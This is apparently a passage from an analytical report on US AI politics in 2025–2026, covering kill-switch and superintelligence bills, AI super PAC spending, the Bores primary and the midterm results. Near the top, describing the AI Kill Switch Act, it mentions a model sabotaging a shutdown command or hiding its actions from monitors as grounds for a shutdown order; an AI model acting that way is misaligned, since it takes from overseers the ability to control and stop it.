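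| AI Emergency Button Act | John Kennedy (R) | Make developers build in a way to shut models down | Senate fast track blocked, September 2026 |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Sanders (I), Casar (D) | Ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI | Presented September 2026 |
| Data centre moratorium | Sanders (I), Ocasio-Cortez (D) | Stop construction of AI data centres | Proposed by spring 2026 |

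The AI Kill Switch Act is the most detailed attempt at a bipartisan rule. According to Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act*, it would cover companies whose systems used computing power worth more than $100 million and brought in at least $500 million a year. It would therefore not apply to most challengers. Covered companies would have to keep the ability to limit or shut down their models. The Department of Homeland Security could order them to do so if, for example, a model sabotaged a shutdown command or hid its actions from monitors, or if its unintended behaviour killed at least 10 people or did $100 million in damage. Officials would have to make the order proportionate to the danger, so they might start by having the company disable one of the model's abilities.

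The bipartisan bill would let officials act once damage reached a tenth of the level required by Anthropic's October draft, without first persuading a judge. Companies that disobeyed could be fined up to $20 million a day, according to *Kill switches for most powerful AI models proposed by Bipartisan bill* (James, 2026).

The bill also exempts incidents during red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a system misbehave. This exemption is sensible for contained tests, but the attack on Hugging Face, which had alarmed Congress that month, began in a test of hacking ability. A company's lawyers might argue that the exemption covers such attacks too.

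### Where the alliance broke

The clearest break between left and right came over antitrust. In April 2025 Bannon called Lina Khan, who had led the FTC under President Biden, "one of the more important political figures in this country". By November Khan was helping to lead the transition team of Zohran Mamdani, New York's left-wing mayor-elect, and Bannon wanted the government to investigate whether Mamdani was in the country legally. Axios' *AI+ Government* (2025) presents this as a sign that the alliance against large technology companies had collapsed, but reports no quarrel between Khan and Bannon.

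Their estrangement probably mattered less than Trump's friendships with the leaders of technology companies. The FTC and the Justice Department enforce antitrust law, and both answer to him. An alliance in Congress can't easily make them break up a company, though it can defeat a bill he supports. Douglas Farrar, a former FTC official, told Axios that Trump's populist supporters seemed to have lost their influence over his agenda.

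The data centre moratorium that Sanders supported divided Democrats. Warner called it "idiocy" in the spring of 2026, though he had just signed a letter with Hawley, a Republican populist, and seven other senators from both parties asking for better statistics on AI and jobs. Some Republicans were closer to Sanders on the moratorium than Warner was. Tom Leonard, a candidate for governor of Michigan, wanted a one-year moratorium in his state, and Republicans in other states, including Oklahoma and Maryland, made similar proposals.

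Other Democrats moved towards Sanders's position because voters did. Axios reports that Governors JB Pritzker of Illinois, Josh Shapiro of Pennsylvania and Wes Moore of Maryland had offered data centres generous tax breaks, then retreated within months as opposition grew. Their retreat does not necessarily reflect any opinion about superintelligence.

Republican states tested whether the alliance could pass laws as well as protect them. In March 2026, 50 Republican state lawmakers complained to Trump that officials were pressing states to abandon AI bills, Axios' *AI+ Government* (2026) reported on 6 March. By then a White House memo had helped defeat a Utah bill on AI transparency and children's safety. Florida's Senate passed an AI bill of rights that DeSantis supported, but the state's House speaker refused to take it up. In 2025 opponents had needed to defeat only one measure in one chamber,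 whereas a new law must pass both chambers and a hostile speaker alone can block it.

The same obstacle makes it hard to know how many members of Congress would support the federal bills. In mid-September House Speaker Mike Johnson signalled that the House would not act on AI before a six-week recess that ended after the election, although a bipartisan group of ten members had urged House leaders to speed up the pending bills. In the Senate, Kennedy tried to fast-track his bill on 16 September by asking for unanimous consent, but Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, objected. Anews' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026) reports that Paul asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into software that checks prescriptions. Because any one senator can block a unanimous consent request, his objection reveals little about how the others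 would vote.

Politicians from both parties have agreed in some detail on testing, shutdown orders and job statistics, and party leaders may have prevented votes that the alliance would have won. The theory that a shared opponent produces only vetoes is therefore too strong. It fits broader laws better, because these raise the question of what to do with state rules. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a Senate draft that would impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the government block unsafe models, but would also override state AI laws. Anyone who fought the moratorium would have to decide whether the new federal rules were worth losing the state laws.

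The next Congress will be a better test. Bills that don't pass before it meets in January will lapse, but their sponsors can reintroduce them. Stanton wrote in a November report on Amodei's five principles that Democrats were due to take control of both houses in January, which would end Johnson's power to keep such bills off the House floor. Lieu has already asked Democratic leaders for a bipartisan committee on AI. Most bills will still need 60 votes in the Senate, and Trump can veto whatever passes.

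### Whose help safety advocates should want

People who campaign for AI safety can seek allies among the companies or among the populists, but allying with one makes it harder to ally with the other. A company such as Anthropic employs the people who understand the models best, and members of Congress will read its draft bills. But a company's support can lead people to suspect that the campaign serves the company. Ruwa Romman, a Georgia state representative who ran for governor, said in February that "Anthropic is advocating for itself, just like every corporation". At that point no super PAC, including the ones Anthropic backed, had aligned itself with populist candidates like her.

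The company can also use its access for something advocates don't want. In *AI #191*, Mowshowitz criticises Anthropic's draft as weaker than the Frontier Act, which Obernolte and Trahan are promoting in the House. He thinks Anthropic's first explanations made things worse and Amodei's later response was better, but still finds the situation "troubling". Advocates who had depended on Anthropic to argue for the stronger bill would instead have faced its rival draft.

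The populists bring far more people. One industry source told Axios that voters' calls about data centres had become "ubiquitous" in congressional offices of both parties. But few of those callers were probably asking for tests of whether a model hides its abilities. A campaign that relied on them might win a pause in construction, then lose their support before Congress considered what companies may train in the data centres already running.

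Populist allies can also ask for more than an advocate thinks wise. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, praised Sanders and Casar for "taking superintelligence seriously" but did not endorse their ban because he preferred "a more measured approach". This lets him keep talking to Republicans who would never vote for a Department of Artificial Intelligence, but it leaves Sanders with one fewer ally outside the left.

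After the September warnings, Russell Fry, a South Carolina Republican, and Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat, announced a House caucus for small AI businesses. They want it to begin work on a federal framework and give those businesses a say in it. A safety rule would be harder to dismiss as a barrier to small firms if those firms had helped write it, though they have their own interests and might simply ask for exemptions.

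### Complaints about the messengers

By late October both parties were tired of hearing from AI executives. Curi (2026) reported on 24 October, in *Washington's message to AI execs*, that even officials who favour AI wanted the companies' founders to build their products safely and stop talking. Republican Senator John Curtis of Utah said the industry was "tripping over their own shoelaces" in trying to show the public AI's value. Republican Senator Bernie Moreno of Ohio had sent Amodei a letter complaining of his "panic-inducing commentary".

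Democrats had a different complaint. Khanna accused executives like Altman of asking the world to accept some bad outcomes for the sake of the technology, and said nobody could trust billionaires to keep people safe. Chris Murphy, the senator who had spoken of a "death machine" in September, wanted his party to attack the industry's political spending and its closeness to Trump. Moreno thinks Amodei frightens people too much, while Khanna thinks executives aren't worried enough about the danger to protect anyone, so their shared annoyance wouldn't help them much in drafting a law.

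Administration officials had a more specific grievance because Amodei had attended Trump's gathering on 29 September without mentioning incidents in which Anthropic's models had affected government websites. The company told officials on 8 October and published an account the following evening. One official told Curi, "They were hiding the ball." Anthropic replied that it had briefed the White House and the agencies once its reviews were complete.

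The company's draft bill then annoyed people further, because it would override state laws, something the company had earlier opposed, and because its threshold of 50 deaths sounded callous. The criticism of the threshold was rather unfair, since California's law uses a similar number. OpenAI also faced criticism from Alex Bores, a Democratic member of New York's state assembly, who called its proposals vague and said that it ultimately wanted to stop states from regulating.

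If the warnings were meant to win over lawmakers, they were not working well by October. But silence from the executives would not serve the public. The same officials who wanted to hear less about catastrophe were angry that Anthropic had not told them about its incidents sooner. These officials could reasonably ask for fewer predictions and quicker reports. At the time, federal law still did not require either company to report incidents.

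## Campaign money and voters in the 2026 midterm elections

While Congress put off voting on AI rules, both sides of the dispute spent heavily to influence the midterm elections. This spending is relevant to the capture claim because a company that wants rules to protect its market position should support candidates who would pass them.

### Two networks of committees

Most of the money went through super PACs, committees that may raise and spend unlimited amounts on elections but may not give to candidates or coordinate spending with them. The first big AI network, Leading the Future, launched in August 2025. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that the network wants light regulation and a single national rulebook that overrides state laws. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each. Other donors include their venture capital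 firm, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and his wife Anna, and Joe Lonsdale, a co-founder of the data company Palantir. The network supports Democrats through Think Big and Republicans through American Mission.

Leading the Future reported to the Federal Election Commission that it received $50.3 million and spent $11.0 million between August and December 2025. The network also claimed to have raised $125 million in that period, but NOTUS explains that this total included affiliated committees and nonprofits. Koltai (2026), in *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs*, attributes the $125 million to official filings, which seems too high. The main committee had spent about $52 million by the end of October and had just over $20 million left at the end of the campaign. Together, those amounts are much closer to the $75.1 million listed by the tracker Citation Needed.

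The rival network, Public First, wants stronger safeguards. Its central organization, Public First Action, is a nonprofit that doesn't have to name its donors. It said in June that it had raised more than $80 million. Koltai found that it had given $15.4 million to Jobs and Democracy, a super PAC for Democrats, $7.9 million to Defending Our Values, a super PAC for Republicans, and $1 million to a bipartisan super PAC. Amodei personally gave the network $1 million, according to *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026).

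Both networks make it hard to follow their money. Transformer, a news site that covers AI politics and is fairly sympathetic to safety advocates, published *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who’s funding them*. The Campaign Legal Center complained to the election commission that Think Big and American Mission, on the other side, had each sent more than 90% of their spending to two Delaware corporations. The corporations had registered on the same day and gave mail centres as their addresses, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Super PACs Are Improperly Hiding Payments, FEC Complaint Says* (2026).

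| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Wants | Light federal rules that override state laws | Stronger safeguards |
| Best-known backers | Andreessen, Horowitz, the Brockmans | Amodei, Anthropic (not for elections) |
| Spent on the midterms | At least $54 million | Over $63 million, by its own count |
| Candidates who won | 41 of 48, with two races uncalled | 10 of 17 |

The last two rows come from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*. Stan's lower total of $79 million for all AI super PACs covers only House and Senate seats. Leading the Future also spent on state races, and Public First's own figure may include advertising by its nonprofit. In June an anonymous tracker, *The AI Industry's Bid to Buy the 2026 Elections*, listed two dormant Meta committees with $65 million unspent between them. Musk spent more than $445 million on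 the elections, several times as much as both AI networks combined.

### What Anthropic's gift paid for

In February 2026 Anthropic gave Public First Action $20 million. Many news outlets reported that the money would pay for campaign advertisements, and neither organisation corrected them. In April Anthropic told Transformer that it had forbidden the group to use the gift to influence federal elections. It disclosed this only after a reporter asked whether the gift broke a law against political contributions by government contractors. Transformer's *Anthropic’s donations can’t be used to influence elections* points out that the confusion probably helped Public First, because politicians thought it had a rich company behind it. When Anthropic (2026) gave another $20 million in July, it stated the restriction openly.

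The restricted money could still help with elections indirectly. A nonprofit like Public First Action cannot make campaigning its primary activity, which lawyers usually take to mean that campaigning must stay below half of its spending. Under that limit, a group with $40 million from other donors could spend just under $20 million on elections. If a company then gives it $40 million for public education, the group can spend nearly all of the other donors' $40 million on elections. Anthropic can therefore truthfully say that none of its money was spent on elections, but its gift may have allowed the group to spend more on them.

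OpenAI's separation from Leading the Future is partly a formality. The company says it is staying out of the midterms, but its president, Brockman, gives to the group "in a personal capacity".

### Advertisements that leave out AI

Koltai analysed more than 300 online video campaigns and found that the advertisements often didn't mention AI. Leading the Future funded one that praised a Utah Democrat, Ben McAdams, because he "fought back against MAGA", and another that called a Texas Republican, Chris Gober, a "MAGA warrior". Public First's committees also changed their attitude to Trump to suit the audience. Wieder reported in the Los Angeles Times that one of the AI networks' advertisements quoted Trump as saying "Celeste Maloy will never let you down". Maloy, a Utah Republican whom Public First supported, has introduced a bill on evaluating AI systems for nuclear risks.

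Leaving AI out of the advertisements makes sense if a donor mainly wants a friendly member of Congress. Voters in a Republican primary will respond more to Trump's praise than to a promise about model evaluations, and the winner will know who paid for the advertisement either way. But a victory for a candidate with AI money is weak evidence of what voters think of AI, because many of them couldn't have known that the industry was involved. The Texas Tribune (2026) makes the same complaint about the committees' names, which don't suggest a link to AI.

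### Alex Bores and New York's 12th district

The networks' biggest fight was over a safe Democratic seat in Manhattan. Alex Bores, the lead sponsor of New York's RAISE Act, ran in the Democratic primary on 23 June. He wanted independent safety tests for frontier models and contingency plans that might include a kill switch. In April he proposed taxing AI use and stakes in the leading AI companies to pay people whose jobs AI had displaced.

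Leading the Future entered the race in November 2025, and by the time of the primary Bores was the only candidate it had opposed. It wanted to make an example of him, as the crypto industry's super PAC, Fairshake, had done in 2024 when it spent more than $40 million against Senator Sherrod Brown of Ohio, who then lost his seat. The advertisements criticised Bores for having worked at Palantir and for taking donations from its employees, rather than for regulating AI, though Leading the Future itself took money from Palantir's co-founder. Bores says he left the company over its work on immigration enforcement, according to *A New York House primary has become an AI industry family feud* (Brown, Izaguirre and Riccardi, 2026).

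Other donors then came to his defence. The table uses the figures in Transformer's *What Alex Bores’ defeat tells us about AI politics*.

| Source of the money | Side | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs and Democracy (Public First) | For Bores | Over $13 million |
| You Can Push Back (Chris Larsen, a crypto executive and Anthropic investor) | For Bores | $3.3 million |
| DREAM NYC (AI workers and others worried about AI risk) | For Bores | $2.5 million |
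| Leading the Future | Against Bores | Over $8 million |
| Michael Bloomberg, former mayor | For Micah Lasher | At least $10 million |

Lasher won with about 39% of the vote to Bores's 34 or 35%. Including Bloomberg's money, outside spending was close to even, at about $19 million for Bores and $18 million for Lasher or against Bores. Some people concluded that the industry had bought the seat, and others that safety money had failed to buy it despite being more than twice the industry's total, but both accounts leave out Bloomberg's spending.

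Lasher also had the endorsements of Jerry Nadler, the retiring congressman, and Governor Kathy Hochul, both of whom he had worked for. Bores's chance of winning on the prediction market Kalshi rose from 10% when Leading the Future entered the race to 31% the day before the vote. An independent poll in April had him nine points behind, and polls in May showed a gap of four points or less, some with him ahead. Leading the Future's attack may have made him better known, as some of his supporters argue, but he also had seven months to campaign and a great deal of help.

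The result was also not clearly a defeat for AI regulation. Lasher supported a national moratorium on data centre construction, and said in his victory speech that he would not take his cues from either of the "two big AI companies" with an interest in the race. Leading the Future saw the author of the RAISE Act lose, but it may have wasted its $8 million if it wanted a congressman who would leave the industry alone.

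Whether other politicians learned to avoid the subject matters more, but some people on Leading the Future's own side also seem to have doubts about the spending. Brockman, who had already given $25 million that year, withdrew a planned gift of the same size after many OpenAI employees objected. Ron Conway, the network's only named Democratic donor, said he wouldn't give again. In October Altman said that AI money in politics was clearly not working. Public First Action, an AI safeguards group, said it raised $20 million in the last ten days of June, and its organisers credited a backlash against attacks on candidates who favour regulation (Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026)).

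### Why a win rate says little about influence

Candidates backed by Leading the Future won about 85% of their races, and those backed by Public First won about 59%. This difference does not establish that Leading the Future was better at elections.

A committee can have a high win rate even if its money changes nothing. If it backs 40 candidates who each have a 98% chance of winning without its help, and eight who each have a 50% chance, it should expect about 43 wins out of 48, or 90%. A committee that backed only the eight close races and raised each candidate's chance to 60% would expect to win about five of them. Its win rate would be much lower, but it would have added almost one seat to the expected result.

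Fairshake claimed to have backed the winner in 86 of 93 races. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, found that its candidates won all 74 races in which they were the favourites but only 10 of 18 others. About half of its $154.5 million went to candidates who lost.

Leading the Future's spending followed a similar pattern. Sledge calculated in late October that only 5% of the two AI networks' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. Most of the rest went to primaries, where advertising helps a little-known candidate more. The largest general-election effort came late, when two committees linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million trying to keep Darline Graham, a Republican senator from South Carolina, in office. Her Democratic opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline" and won in a state that Trump had carried by 18 points.

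Knowing how many seats the money changed would not be enough to measure its influence on policy, because some winners don't do what their donors hoped. Leading the Future spent more than $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, who won the race for governor of Florida and then endorsed state AI rules that the network's funders oppose. McAdams, one of its main beneficiaries, now wants federal guardrails. Jimmy Panetta, a California Democrat who received nearly $600,000 in support, talks about "preserving American innovation and competitiveness", which is closer to what the network wants, though he may have held that view before it supported him.

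On the other hand, a committee can lose every race and still frighten the winners. It can also gain access to members who don't owe it their seats. This is particularly useful to Leading the Future, because blocking a bill takes fewer allies than passing one. After the election, its spokesman, Jesse Hunt, reminded supporters of regulation that they would need 60 votes in the Senate. The best evidence of influence would be members who changed their position on a bill after the money arrived, but there will be little such evidence until the new Congress votes.

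### What the split in the industry shows

Members of the AI industry spent tens of millions of dollars trying to defeat one another's candidates, which would be unlikely if the whole industry were coordinating warnings of catastrophe to win protective rules. The Bores race is especially hard to reconcile with that theory. The RAISE Act, which Bores sponsored, treats OpenAI and Anthropic alike, since both are far above its $500 million revenue threshold. If it protected large companies from small ones, OpenAI should have gained as much as Anthropic, yet OpenAI's president helped pay for the campaign against Bores.

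The split fits a narrower version of the capture claim, in which one company seeks an advantage over another. Anthropic might, for example, support a safety law that mostly requires what it already does. But if such a law cost a rival $20 million a year more than it cost Anthropic, the difference would be only about 0.1% of what Anthropic earned in the third quarter of 2026, and half of what it gave Public First Action. A company seeking a return on that gift would need to expect much stricter laws, or more customers who choose the supplier they consider safest.

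Public First does not appear to have chosen its candidates for Anthropic's benefit. It backed Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, and Manny Rutinel, an architect of Colorado's AI law, and both won seats in the House. SB 53 puts its heaviest duties on Anthropic and a few competitors. The Colorado law concerns discrimination by AI systems, so support for Rutinel is also hard to reconcile with the suspicion that safety advocates want to draw attention away from present harms.

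Two political networks that disagree about how strictly to regulate AI have both helped Democrats defeat primary opponents to their left. A Public First committee spent more than $1.6 million to help Valerie Foushee, a North Carolina congresswoman, defeat a progressive challenger (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, in *Dems made Big Tech a foil*). Leading the Future spent more than $1 million to help Melissa Bean defeat several candidates to her left in Illinois, according to Fox News' *AI-backed super PAC expands into multiple GOP primaries after claiming early wins*. Both networks may prefer moderates to populists who would stop construction or break up companies. Two races aren't enough to establish that, and Foushee has an obvious attraction for Public First because she co-chairs the House Democrats' commission on AI. But her race suggests that money for AI safety doesn't always help the industry's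 toughest critics.

### What voters said about AI

The most recent national figures come from exit polls. In NBC's exit poll, two thirds of voters said that AI would do society more harm than good, while in its March poll 57% of respondents thought the risks outweighed the benefits. Opinion of AI may well have worsened over a year of cyberattacks and arguments about data centres, but part of the difference could come from the wording of the questions or from the exit poll surveying only people who voted.

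Exit polling also found that 56% of voters called AI and data centres "crucial" or "a major factor" in their decision (Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For 'Leading The Future'*). This is weaker evidence of AI's influence than it seems, because people can call any number of issues a major factor, including some that only confirmed a choice they had already made. The question also combined AI with data centres, so voters worried about electricity bills and voters worried about extinction would have given the same answer.

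Stan reports that voters rejected data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures. Measures usually reach the ballot where people have already organised against a project, so these places aren't a random sample, but such a lopsided result suggests that opponents are more than a noisy minority.

Distrust of AI also crosses party lines, according to polls that Koltai cites, and Transformer found in April that Americans of all political leanings consistently wanted more safeguards. This helps explain why neither network advertised itself as an ally of an AI company. These findings also fit the Republican support for state AI laws described in the last section. Trump's attempt to make the danger of AI a partisan question may have changed some Republicans' minds since September, but a single exit poll can't show that. Pollsters would have to ask the same question before and after his "hoax" posts, or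 run an experiment in which only some people read his opinion before answering.

These questions don't measure whether the public accepts the capture claim. A voter who expects AI to do more harm than good may believe Amodei's essays, or may see him as a salesman whose product will eliminate her job. A useful survey would ask separately whether AI could cause a catastrophe, whether company leaders exaggerate that possibility, and whether the government should regulate the companies. Support for regulation alone doesn't show whether people believe the warnings or distrust the companies.

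### The result in November

Democrats won both houses of Congress. They took Republican Senate seats in Iowa, Kansas, North Carolina, Ohio, South Carolina and Texas, and had flipped at least eight House seats by the morning after the vote, according to Bangladesh Chronicle's *US midterm results*. They also won a majority of governorships for the first time in 20 years (The Nation's *8 Takeaways From Progressives’ Biggest Night in a Generation*).

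AI was prominent in several winning campaigns. Sherrod Brown in Ohio and Gina Hinojosa, who won the race for governor of Texas, both appealed to voters uneasy about data centres. Miller and colleagues called the election a "repudiation of Silicon Valley's biggest donors", and Greg Casar called it an "early tremor" of a larger earthquake over AI.

The election is weak evidence for such large claims, because Democrats did well almost everywhere that year. Voters were angry about the economy and about Trump's war against Iran, which had sharply raised petrol prices. Hakeem Jeffries, who had called the danger of AI "very real" in September, said the morning after the election: "We ran on affordability. We won on affordability." The two explanations overlap, since data centres are partly an affordability issue too because of electricity bills.

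The nickname, the unpopularity of her donors and a national swing against her party could each have contributed to Graham's defeat, and a single result can't show how much each mattered. In Montana, the Republican Aaron Flint lost a House race after American Mission spent $590,428 supporting him. Guardrails Alliance, a group critical of AI companies, spent money against him and can now claim a victory, but Flint might have lost without its spending. A better test would compare Democrats who campaigned on AI with Democrats who didn't, in places that had voted similarly two years earlier. If the first group gained clearly more, campaigning on AI probably won some votes.

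Candidates could oppose the industry and still win. Wiener and Rutinel won after sponsoring AI laws, and Bores, who began his race as an outsider, lost by only a few points. Alex Jacquez, a former adviser to President Biden, expects members of Congress to be "much more frightened" of voters than of pro-AI spending. Leading the Future nevertheless plans to spend again in 2028, according to UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*.

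Fear of voters may not lead to rules on frontier models, though. Jeffries' list of priorities after the election included health costs, other prices, the war and corruption, but not AI.
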